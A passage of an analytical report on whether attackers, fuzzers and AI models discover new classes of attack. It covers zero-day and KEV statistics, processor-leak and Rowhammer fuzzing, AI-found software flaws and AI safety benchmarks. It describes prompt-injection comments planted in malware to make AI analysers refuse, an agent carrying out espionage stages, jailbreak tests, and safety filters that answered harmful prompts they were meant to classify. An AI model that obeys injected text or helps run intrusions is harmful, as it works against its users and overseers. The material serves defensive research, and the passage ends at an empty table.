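A public lag is also weak evidence of when attackers first knew. Schneier told Communications of the ACM that nobody knew whether the NSA or another country had used the processor flaws before 2018. Individual exploits can stay private for years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses a RAND study of one private collection, in which exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, but cautions that the collection was small and may not have been typical.

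## Do real attackers use new attack classes?

Most recorded attacks exploit familiar kinds of flaw, even when the attackers are highly capable. But the records come from what defenders notice and choose to publish, and they capture unfamiliar attacks poorly.

### How novel are zero-days?

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. Zero-days are a natural place to look for new attack classes in real use because they are among the most advanced methods attackers have.

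Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, examined 58 zero-days for Google's Project Zero and found only two that stood out as novel. Memory corruption accounted for 39 of the 58. The most common type, with 17 cases, was use after free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Some of the flaws were already known. Linux developers had discussed one on a public mailing list in 2016 and written a patch but never submitted it, and attackers later used the flaw against Android phones.

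Both novel cases belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's iMessage. The first began with an ordinary integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too big for its allotted space, in code that reads a compressed image format. The exploit then used more than 70,000 commands in that format to build logic circuits, including a 64-bit adder, and ran its next stage on this improvised computer. The second case used only logic errors to escape the phone's sandbox, which confines programs.

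These exploits were remarkable, but the improvised computer is the kind of weird machine that Bratus and colleagues had described ten years earlier. It is therefore reasonable to say that none of the 58 introduced a new attack class.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. It did not assess how many were novel. About 35% of the 2025 zero-days involved memory corruption, and SQL and command injection were common in business equipment with web interfaces. One attack on Android used a type of flaw that may have been new to the public, although attackers had taken the same route before with other flaws.

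Google compiles these counts from its own investigations and from public reports, so they include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Twelve of the 2021 cases came from anonymous reporters and probably became public only because Apple and Google's Android team had recently begun to label exploited flaws in their security notices. The totals also change between reports. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 69 for 2021 instead of 58, and 41 for 2022, but Charrier and colleagues put every year from 2021 to 2024 between 60 and 100.

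### Exploited vulnerabilities by type

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which had 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026. Beardsley, who previously ran the catalogue, explains in *KEVology* that a listed vulnerability must have a CVE number, a reasonable fix or workaround, evidence of real exploitation that CISA accepts, and some relevance to the US government's civilian agencies.

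The second rule matters for new attack classes because it excludes any attack without a practical remedy, however often attackers use it. For example, the catalogue could list a patched flaw in one AI assistant, but not language models' general vulnerability to prompt injection.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) sorts 182 vulnerabilities from the catalogue, covering June 2024 to June 2025, by underlying weakness. MITRE also ranks weaknesses across all published vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone has exploited them, in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The two lists look quite different:

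| Weakness | What goes wrong | Exploited vulnerabilities | Rank among all published vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS command injection | user's text becomes an operating-system command | 20 | 9 |
| Use after free | program uses memory it has released | 14 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | program writes outside its memory area | 12 | 5 |
| Missing authentication | program does not check who is asking | 11 | 21 |
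| Unsafe deserialisation | program rebuilds objects from untrusted data | 11 | 15 |
| Path traversal | user's text reaches files outside the permitted folder | 10 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting | user's text becomes a script in a web page | 7 | 1 |
| SQL injection | user's text becomes part of a database command | 4 | 2 |
| Cross-site request forgery | a user's browser sends a request the user did not intend | 0 | 3 |

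The broader ranking uses 39,080 vulnerability records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

score = frequency × average severity × 100

Both quantities are scaled from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest values in the data. A weakness that people have rarely found gets a low frequency and therefore a low score, however serious it is. The ranking helps people decide which common mistakes to prevent, but it cannot give early warning of a new class.

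Cross-site scripting and SQL injection rank much higher among published flaws than among exploited ones, perhaps partly because scanning tools find them easily. Attackers may also prefer flaws that let them run commands. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) gives another possible reason, which is that some attacks are hard to detect. For example, request forgery can begin with a link sent outside the victim's network, and the request that arrives looks legitimate.

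Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigation firms, supplied the data, which runs from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, by phishing in 16% and by abusing login details in 13%. Exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, replacing stolen login details. Exploiting a vulnerability usually means using a known kind of flaw, so this change does not show that attackers have become more inventive.

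### From demonstration to routine use

SQL injection took about ten years to become a widespread attack. IBM's security researchers saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009, according to eWeek (2009). An event is not necessarily a successful attack, but a change in measurement probably doesn't explain a 120-fold increase. The Pwnie Awards, annual prizes in computer security, cited reports that automated attacks in 2008 had compromised more than half a million websites.

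The technique had not changed much. Tom Cross of IBM told eWeek that criminals had worked out how to make money from it on a large scale. Their automated tools searched for vulnerable sites and added code that redirected visitors to a page of exploits. Before those tools and a way to profit from them existed, the attack was probably worth using only against selected targets.

Code reuse is harder to track in the statistics, which sort attacks by the original flaw rather than by how the attacker exploited it. Public exploit samples existed for only five of Stone's 58 cases, but one attack on Samsung phones shows how ordinary the method has become. The attackers sent malicious images, samples of which people uploaded to a malware-scanning service between July 2024 and February 2025. Charrier and colleagues found that the exploit used jump-oriented programming, a relative of return-oriented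 programming that links pieces of existing code through jumps. The image library had no control-flow integrity, so the attackers faced no significant obstacles beyond having to get around address randomisation.

There is much less evidence about Spectre and Rowhammer. All the Spectre and Rowhammer attacks described in earlier sections were researchers' demonstrations. Stone knew of no zero-day attacks on processor flaws between mid-2014 and the end of 2021, but she listed this as a gap that might reflect poor detection or disclosure. A count of zero-days would also leave out anyone who used Spectre against an unpatched computer after fixes became available. Google's reviews for 2021 and 2025 report no Rowhammer attacks either, but a victim could easily mistake one for faulty memory. At most, this evidence suggests that neither attack has become a common, visible way of breaking into computers.

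| Attack class | Early public account | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added by build tools | 1974, 1984 | Induc, XcodeGhost and SolarWinds |
| Code reuse | 1997 | Samsung exploit, samples from 2024–25 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | mass automated attacks by 2008 |
| Forged certificates using hash collisions | 2008 | Flame, discovered in 2012 |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | none in Google's 2021 and 2025 reviews |
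| Spectre and Meltdown | 2018 | no processor zero-days known to Stone by the end of 2021 |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | malware and software packages in 2026 |

### Real attacks involving AI

Attackers have begun to use prompt injection against AI systems that inspect software. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a script that the group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was designed to install a program that downloads other malware, and it contained a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Computers ignore comments when they run a script, but a language model examining the file reads them. The security company ESET concluded that the attackers wanted the dangerous request to make the model stop analysing the rest of the code.

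In June 2026, researchers found similar text about biological and nuclear weapons in a group of Python packages. The security company Socket said the text could make a poorly designed scanner refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code. These are real attempts by attackers, but the reports do not show how often they succeeded.

This form of prompt injection is unusual because the attacker wants the model to refuse. As in other prompt injections, the model treats text in a file as a request from its user, and its safety training then causes the refusal. A test that counted every refusal as safe behaviour would record this attack as a successful defence.

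Evidence that real attackers have targeted deployed assistants is less clear. The attacks on Bing Chat and Grok described earlier were demonstrations, and the vulnerability record for Amazon's Kiro shows only that an attack was possible.

Attackers also use AI models as tools, mostly for familiar work. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. But they had chosen accounts with enough detail to map onto that catalogue, so the perfect fit is less surprising.

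The ATT&CK catalogue also had no category for what mattered most about one espionage group's attack, an AI agent that links techniques together and decides what to do next. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but had Anthropic's Claude Code carry out many stages of the attack by itself. Using an agent this way made the attack faster and more autonomous, although it did not necessarily break any new security assumption.

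Verizon reached a similar conclusion about malware. Less than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Anthropic supplied some of its own results to Verizon, so this support is not fully independent.

### The argument that known flaws are cheaper

Attackers may have little reason to develop a new kind of attack when old ones still work. Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security says that attackers "continue to prioritize the most reliable paths to compromise", quoted in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). On this view, defenders should spend their limited time on known flaws, and new classes are mainly of academic interest.

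The figures on patching support this. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities they faced in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one completely was 43 days. Attackers also still use old flaws. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) counts 245 additions to the KEV catalogue that year, of which 94 were vulnerabilities from 2024 or earlier, including a Microsoft Excel flaw from 2007.

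An attacker who does not care whom to rob can save a lot of research by using a known flaw. Suppose 40% of organisations have left such a flaw unfixed. An attacker who tries organisations at random will need 2.5 attempts on average to find a vulnerable one. A new attack class that worked on every organisation would save only 1.5 attempts on average, which would rarely justify months of research.

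AI may strengthen this argument for a while by making ordinary flaws easier to find. Google has reported an attacker's zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers are using groups of AI agents to speed up intrusions.

But an attacker who wants one particular target may need a new attack if that target has fixed the flaw, because trying other organisations is no help. The argument that existing attacks are enough therefore applies best to ordinary crime and worst to espionage against well-defended organisations. It also doesn't mean that a new class will stay unused. Injection was once obscure, and it now supplies some of the easy, reliable attacks that make further invention unnecessary.

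### Why the records may understate new attacks

Defenders find it easier to detect attacks that resemble earlier ones. Stone asked whether the 2021 cases looked so familiar "because that's what we know how to detect", and said she would still have expected a few surprises. Charrier and colleagues note that design flaws are harder for manufacturers to detect because the software is behaving as intended. They also counted 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, but think the true number is higher because most of these devices cannot run the usual monitoring software.

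Capable attackers also work to stay hidden. Google could attribute only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, including 18 definitely or probably used by companies that sell surveillance tools, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Security researchers had heard for years about iMessage attacks that needed no action from the victim before FORCEDENTRY provided a public example. Flame's hash collision came to light only after someone caught the program. Neither case involved a new class, but both show that attackers can use an attack for some time without it appearing in any count.

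Secrecy can explain the absence of evidence for any attack, so it justifies uncertainty about how often states use new attack classes, but not a belief that they use them often.

An attack may also be rare because defenders responded to it. In 2019, 75% of Windows zero-days targeted a component called Win32k. Microsoft put more effort into protecting it, and by 2021 its share was 20%. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of all zero-days in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better defences and partly to attackers hiding their work more carefully. Manufacturers began to release defences against Spectre and Meltdown around the time the attacks became public. If few criminals have used these attacks, they may never have been practical enough, or the defences may have made them impractical. If the defences are the reason, it would be a mistake to remove them because nobody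 seems to be attacking.

AI systems can fail without an attacker. For example, an assistant might read an email in which a manager asks colleagues to delete an old set of files, and delete its own user's copy, although nobody meant the request as an instruction to a machine. The assistant has confused data with instructions, as in prompt injection, but nobody developed an exploit, so the cost of developing one is irrelevant. How often this happens depends on how many ordinary emails contain such requests and what the assistant has permission to do. A catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities doesn't measure either of these.

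## Can automated search find unimagined kinds of failure?

People who test software tend to try inputs that seem sensible to them. A program that generates inputs automatically isn't limited in this way, so it can reach situations that no tester or attacker has thought of. But someone still has to write the rule for deciding which results are failures.

### Fuzzing and the test oracle

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run has failed.

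The usual oracle is a crash. As *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) explains, operating systems already report crashes, so this check adds almost no overhead, and it catches many memory errors. It misses an overflow that replaces one valid address with another, because the program may then run to the end and give a wrong result. Many fuzzers therefore add a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses as the program runs and reports invalid ones.

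Neither check would detect SQL injection in a login page like the one Su and Wassermann described. Suppose a fuzzer tries random eight-character passwords made from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. About one in twelve contains a single quote mark, which usually makes the database query ungrammatical. The database rejects the query, and the site reports a failed login. Nothing has crashed or touched the wrong memory, so the fuzzer records a normal run. If the fuzzer produced a password that made the query's condition always true, the site would log it in, and the fuzzer would still record a normal run.

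A tester could use a narrow oracle that reports every syntax error from the database. It would flag a problem after a dozen or so attempts, but only someone who already suspected how the site builds its queries would think to use it. A broader oracle is the rule that a random password must never log anyone in. This requires no knowledge of SQL and would also catch other ways around the login. But the fuzzer would have to assemble a complete working attack by chance, which could take far longer.

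### Oracles that compare results

Some oracles work without anyone knowing the right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Database Management System Fuzzing* (2023) describes differential oracles, which run the same query on two database systems and report any differences in the results, and metamorphic oracles, which check that related queries give consistent results.

*Scaling Automated Database System Testing* (2025) covers TLP, a metamorphic method that splits a query into three, which return the rows where some condition is true, false or unknown. Together, these should return the same rows as the original query. If the original returns 100 rows and the parts return 60, 30 and 9, at least one of the results is wrong. Sanitizers cannot detect logic errors like this one, which is why browser researchers use differential oracles, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

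Few tools look for security failures in particular. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) compared twelve systems that adjust their tests to earlier results and found only two with oracles specific to security. One looked for memory corruption and failed assertions, and the other for patterns of known vulnerability classes. The rest relied on general signs such as crashes, which don't reveal a login bypass or a side channel.

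### Checking processors against a contract

Side channels are especially hard to test for because the processor still computes the right answer. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a contract that specifies what information each instruction is allowed to reveal. The tool runs random programs and looks for leaks that the contract does not permit.

It compares pairs of runs. For any program *P*, inputs *D* and *D*′, and starting state *C* of the processor's caches and predictors, the rule is:

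if Contract(*P*, *D*) = Contract(*P*, *D*′), then Leak(*P*, *D*, *C*) = Leak(*P*, *D*′, *C*)

In other words, if the contract says an attacker should be unable to tell two inputs apart, the processor's side effects must not distinguish them either. For example, suppose a program reads item *x* of a list that starts at address 100. Then, only if *y* is below 10, it reads item *y* of a list that starts at address 200. The contract lets an attacker learn which addresses the program reads in normal execution, but nothing about discarded work. With *x* set to 10, two runs might look like this:

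| | *y* = 20 | *y* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the contract allows the program to reveal | 110 | 110 |
| Addresses the processor reveals after guessing wrongly | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |

The first row matches but the second does not, so the tool reports a violation. This is a small example of Spectre's bounds-check attack, and the tool found it without being given a description of Spectre. Researchers can then loosen the contract to permit this leak and run the tool again to look for others.

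On an ordinary desktop computer, Revizor took about five minutes on average to find the bounds-check leak. It also rediscovered attacks that read leftover data from a processor's internal buffers. Its new findings were two variants of known Spectre attacks, in which the time taken by a division affected whether a later read reached the cache. Existing defences already stopped both, so the team did not report them to Intel. An anonymous reviewer who reran the experiments came across another new variant.

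The contract is a broad test for leaks, but the tool can apply it only to what the tool measures. This version measured one cache, and Oleksenko and colleagues warned that a future leak might not show up there. They also stressed that finding no violations did not prove that none existed.

### A leak that its finders could not explain

A later version of the tool tested the boundaries between programs, the operating-system kernel and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran almost 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD processors over 88 machine-days. The tool detected all six known kinds of leak that the tests could have revealed and four new ones, and raised two false alarms. When the team repeated the tests that had found leaks, using different random programs,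 the tool missed the leak 4% of the time.

The most serious new leak let one virtual machine on an AMD Zen 4 processor read another's recently used memory, one bit at a time. The researchers had a program that demonstrated the leak but did not know what caused it.

AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) explained the leak. The processor looks up data in its nearest cache using a short tag based on the address a program uses. Two virtual machines can use the same address for different data, so the tag may match even though the cache holds the wrong data. The processor then briefly treats the read as complete and passes the wrong data to later instructions. These instructions do not fetch anything into the cache, so the usual Spectre methods cannot recover the data, but the data can change how long other instructions take. In the program that Revizor found,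 this timing determined whether a later read left a trace in the cache that the tool could detect.

AMD called these attacks "a new class of speculative side channels". It does not give every side channel that label, and assessed another one in its Zen processors as a variant of known techniques. The new leaks had a different root cause from earlier ones and needed new microcode and changes to operating systems. But they broke the same general assumption as Spectre and Meltdown, that work the processor throws away leaks no information.

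This is good evidence that automated search can find a failure whose mechanism nobody had imagined. People had narrowed the search to tests whose conditions had made at least one earlier leak possible, but they had not told the tool what the new leak would look like.

### Attacks derived from a formal model

In *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime*, Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi (2018) used a tool, later published as CheckMate, that does not need a real chip. They gave it a formal model of how a processor carries out instructions and a pattern of events that would let an attacker learn something. The tool represents each possible execution as a graph, with arrows showing the order of events, and uses a logic solver to find short programs whose graphs contain the pattern.

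The tool produced programs that represent Spectre and Meltdown when it was given the cache pattern both attacks use. It also produced two new attacks, including SpectrePrime, from an older cache-timing pattern. In the new attacks, a speculative write on one processor core removes data from another core's cache, and the attacker detects the removal because reading the data again is slow. On a MacBook, SpectrePrime recovered data with 99.95% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for Spectre.

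Trippel and colleagues described these attacks as variants and expected the same software fixes to work, although hardware protection would probably have to differ. The result was still useful for checking defences, some of which assumed that a write cannot affect the cache until the processor is sure it should happen. Oleksenko and colleagues later used Revizor to show that this assumption was false on one Intel design. But Trippel and colleagues' tool depends on its inputs, and given a model without speculation, it would have produced neither Spectre nor its variants.

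### Searching for new Rowhammer patterns

With Rowhammer, the oracle is simple. The tester fills memory with known values, hammers some rows and checks whether any bit has changed. The difficulty is choosing which rows to open, in what order and how often.

In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) tested 42 recent DDR4 modules and found that no known Rowhammer pattern flipped a single bit. The settings stored on most of the modules listed any number of row openings as safe. The team used a custom memory controller to study the built-in defence and learned how to overload it with decoy rows. Their fuzzer then varied the number and position of the rows and found patterns that flipped bits in modules from all three major manufacturers.

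In *BLACKSMITH*, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues (2022) stopped opening every row equally often. This created an enormous search space, with more than 10²³⁴⁴⁷ ways to distribute the openings in one of their examples. Experiments with random patterns showed that order, regularity and intensity mattered most, so they built a fuzzer that varied how often it opened each row, when it did so and how many times consecutively. The fuzzer flipped bits on all 40 modules they tested.

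Jattke and colleagues describe these as a new class of access patterns, but the attacks are still Rowhammer, since they disturb the same cells in the same way. People thought of hammering unevenly, and the fuzzer found patterns too complicated to work out by hand.

### Language models as attackers and judges

Automated red teaming of AI models uses a similar arrangement. One model writes attacks, the target responds, and the oracle is usually another model that judges the response. This judge can apply rules written in ordinary language, such as "the assistant should not mislead the user", that would be very hard to turn into a conventional program.

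An attacking model rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it, so researchers also reward variety. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, keeps a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and tries to find a strong attack for every square. This produces a much wider range of attacks, but people choose the types of harm and styles of attack that make up the grid.

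Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is more open-ended. A researcher briefly describes a situation, and an auditing model invents the details, plays the user, simulates any tools and adapts to what the target model does. A judge model then scores the conversation for a list of worrying behaviours. The first trial tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts with a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs.

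Petri can therefore find an unexpected route to a behaviour on its list, and Bloom can estimate how common a behaviour is once someone has described it. A different kind of failure may appear in a transcript without affecting any score. In Anthropic's tests of Bloom, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, but both sets of scores were for behaviours described in advance.

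A judge can also misclassify the failures it is shown. It might count every refusal as safe, including the kind that UAC-0099 tried to provoke with its malware. Text injected into a transcript may contain instructions for the judge.

### What AI models found in software in 2026

AI models can also look for vulnerabilities by reading code, without waiting for a crash. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model found an 18-year-old flaw this way in EDK II, the basis of the firmware that starts most computers. Google had found it separately in May, using a system built on its Gemini models. An attacker on the network could send oversized error messages to a machine while it was starting up and take control before the operating system loaded. In the laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure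 Boot, which is supposed to block unsigned operating systems. The flaw was a buffer overflow, the same class of flaw that the Morris worm exploited in 1988.

Anthropic also reported that an unreleased model had built five exploit chains, some of which combined several flaws into one attack. The chain against the Chrome browser used four flaws to get from a web page to running code on the computer. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes them as memory corruption, an escape from the JavaScript engine's memory sandbox, a race condition (a flaw that depends on the order in which two operations finish) and a use after free. These types of flaw were familiar, but linking them took great skill, and Anthropic said that only a few specialist teams had done such work before. Anthropic did not say exactly what people contributed at each step.

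In July, Adam Kues of the company Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine the source code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that he adapted instructions originally written for difficult mathematical problems. The model found an SQL injection flaw that could be exploited without logging in, then a complicated way to use it to run code on the server. Searchlight Cyber says that attackers were using the flaw less than two days after the patch came out. SQL injection had first been described publicly more than 27 years earlier.

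The October flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, are harder to classify. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found them. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged as details leaked, according to *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026). OffSeq, which tracks security threats, lists two critical flaws that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Many kinds of flaw have this effect, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism was new.

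An earlier PHP discovery clearly belonged to a known class of flaw. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a use-after-free in a function that had produced vulnerabilities for years. In November, the same security company, Calif, used an OpenAI model to find memory corruption in Java. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the researcher found the flaw in an hour and developed an exploit in two more, using less than $200 of computing.

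The largest published collection also consists mostly of familiar kinds of vulnerability. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Of the nearly one hundred CVE records it lists publicly, about two-thirds involve reading or writing outside a memory area or using memory after its release. Most of the others have familiar labels too, such as SQL injection and path traversal. The only one labelled "other" is a stack buffer overflow, which is also a familiar kind.

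Some of the records concern cryptographic software. In wolfSSL, an encryption library, anyone could forge a certain type of signature by setting both of its numbers to zero. Java had accepted all-zero signatures in a related scheme until it was fixed in 2022. In another wolfSSL flaw, a counter wrapped around when a message was longer than four gigabytes, which let attackers forge the code that protects the message from tampering. Unlike differential cryptanalysis, these errors in the programs did not reveal a weakness in the ciphers or signature schemes.

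### Has AI conceived a new attack class?

None of the AI-found flaws whose mechanisms are described above belongs to a new class. This is better evidence of how people have used the models than of what the models could do. Researchers mostly ask for vulnerabilities in a particular program, and then someone has to confirm each report. A buffer overflow is easy to confirm with a sanitizer, but it takes more argument to show that software is dangerous when it works as intended.

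Such a claim might also go unreviewed or unfixed. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate findings from Anthropic's models, prioritising the most severe, and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic notes that maintainers may still decline to fix a real flaw because it falls outside their project's threat model. The first instance of a new class could easily meet that response. Microsoft told Forristal's colleague that SQL injection was not a problem, and the record for dependency confusion in pip listed the behaviour as intended.

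The best examples of search finding an unimagined failure come from systems with a broader goal, where people defined what counted as a failure without saying how it might happen. Revizor looked for any information leak that the contract did not allow. The program that beat KataGo at Go was rewarded for winning, and it discovered the ring attack although nobody had suggested that rings were a weakness.

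People also did the work that followed. AMD's engineers identified the cause of the leak, and a Go expert studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy himself. To conceive a new class of attack in the fuller sense, an AI system would have to identify the broken assumption and use it to predict attacks that work on other systems. Language models can at least attempt this because they can explain their findings and read about systems they have not tested, whereas a fuzzer can only output the input that caused the failure.

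## Do AI evaluations test only for failures already imagined?

Developers judge language models partly with evaluation suites, which are fixed collections of tests. Someone has to decide in advance what to try and, as with a fuzzer's oracle, what counts as a failure. Past suites have left out whole attack classes, including prompt injection and many-shot jailbreaking.

### When tests for the two classes appeared

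"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, discussed possible harms at length, including misuse for disinformation, spam and phishing, and measured bias about gender, race and religion. It did not test whether the model would obey instructions in the text it was processing.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was mainly about in-context learning, and it showed that GPT-3 often did better with more examples in its prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same ability. But it would be unfair to say that the researchers missed this attack, because OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to refuse anything and its context window held only 2,048 tokens.

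In March 2023, six months after prompt injection became public, OpenAI released a system card describing GPT-4's risks and how the company had tested them. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model, and the card included examples of jailbreaks, but prompt injection was not among its twelve risk areas.

Anthropic published its model card for Claude 2 in July 2023, when it already offered a context window of 100,000 tokens. In an automated test, the model gave possibly harmful answers to four of 328 harmful prompts. Nine months later, Anil and colleagues published their many-shot attack on Claude 2.0.

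Academic tests of prompt injection appeared sooner. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro measured it on GPT-3 in November 2022, two months after the attack became public. BIPIA, a benchmark for the indirect form, followed in December 2023. By early 2025 developers were reporting rates too. In its card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI reported that 23% of injections succeeded after safeguards. Anthropic reported in its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model and its safeguards blocked 88%. The developers' delay was partly reasonable, since few earlier products let a model act on what it read.

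The paper that announced many-shot jailbreaking also contained the first measurements of it. In both cases, the tests came after someone had discovered the attack.

### What current suites contain

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety suite for a model developed at Thomson Reuters. The suite's 11,167 cases consist of 3,867 basic prompts in seven risk areas, from unreliable information to harmful content, and 7,300 altered versions. Some alterations wrap the prompt in a known jailbreak template or in markup that imitates an official instruction. Others disguise it by encoding it in Base64, replacing letters with digits, or substituting look-alike characters.

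The suite leaves out adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker revises a prompt after seeing the model's answer. These prompts cannot be fixed in advance because they would differ for each model. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons fair, but it excludes the kind of attack that was most effective against the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

With reasoning on, Thomson passed 93.35% of the cases, while the Qwen model it was built from passed 95.93%. Another AI model, GLM-5.2, generated about two-thirds of the basic prompts and graded every answer. Nobody compared its grades with human judgements. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general safety certification.

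A larger effort comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered and then rewritten using known jailbreaks. They report the difference as a resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

The average difference was 7.57 percentage points (88.92% − 81.35%). The benchmark excludes attacks spread over several messages, agents that use tools, images, and tampering with training data. MLCommons selects its jailbreaks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and does not develop new ones for the benchmark.

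Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the prompt asks. Such a model would do well on this benchmark, but its score would be weak evidence of how it would handle a jailbreak with an unfamiliar form. MLCommons keeps its exact attacks secret, which stops developers from training on them but does not extend the test to attacks that nobody has published or submitted.

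Automation can shorten the delay between discovering an attack and testing for it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable attacks, but it needs a paper to work from. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists eight assumptions that the field relies on without validating, and ranks "a fixed attack suite represents safety" as the most consequential.

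Evaluation suites can also be slow to add well-known attack classes. The alterations listed for the Thomson suite do not include many-shot jailbreaking, more than two years after that attack was published.

### Published prompts and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters, which are separate models that decide whether to block a prompt. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones, many of which presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. The filter with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

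However, the two sets are not directly comparable. By the study's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that blocks almost nothing gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it treats harmful prompts the same way in both. Young's overall figures can be used to calculate results for the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

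| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts blocked | Harmful new prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

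The three best filters did block far fewer of the new harmful prompts. The last two hardly changed, so LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent loss of 26 points came almost entirely from the mix of prompts.

Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the filters' training data, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this. The new prompts may also be harder, since they were designed to get through. It is debatable whether a filter should block some of them. One published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a filter could reasonably allow. The study did not test many-shot jailbreaking, and disguising a request as business is hardly a new class of attack. The results therefore show that filters can do badly even on new instances of a familiar kind of attack.

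The study also found a failure that its "block" and "allow" categories did not cover. Two of the filters sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Automated checks flagged this in 13.6% of one filter's responses and 11.1% of the other's.

### Attacks that adapt to the answers

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with four automated methods, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

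| Method | Learns from the target's answers? | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
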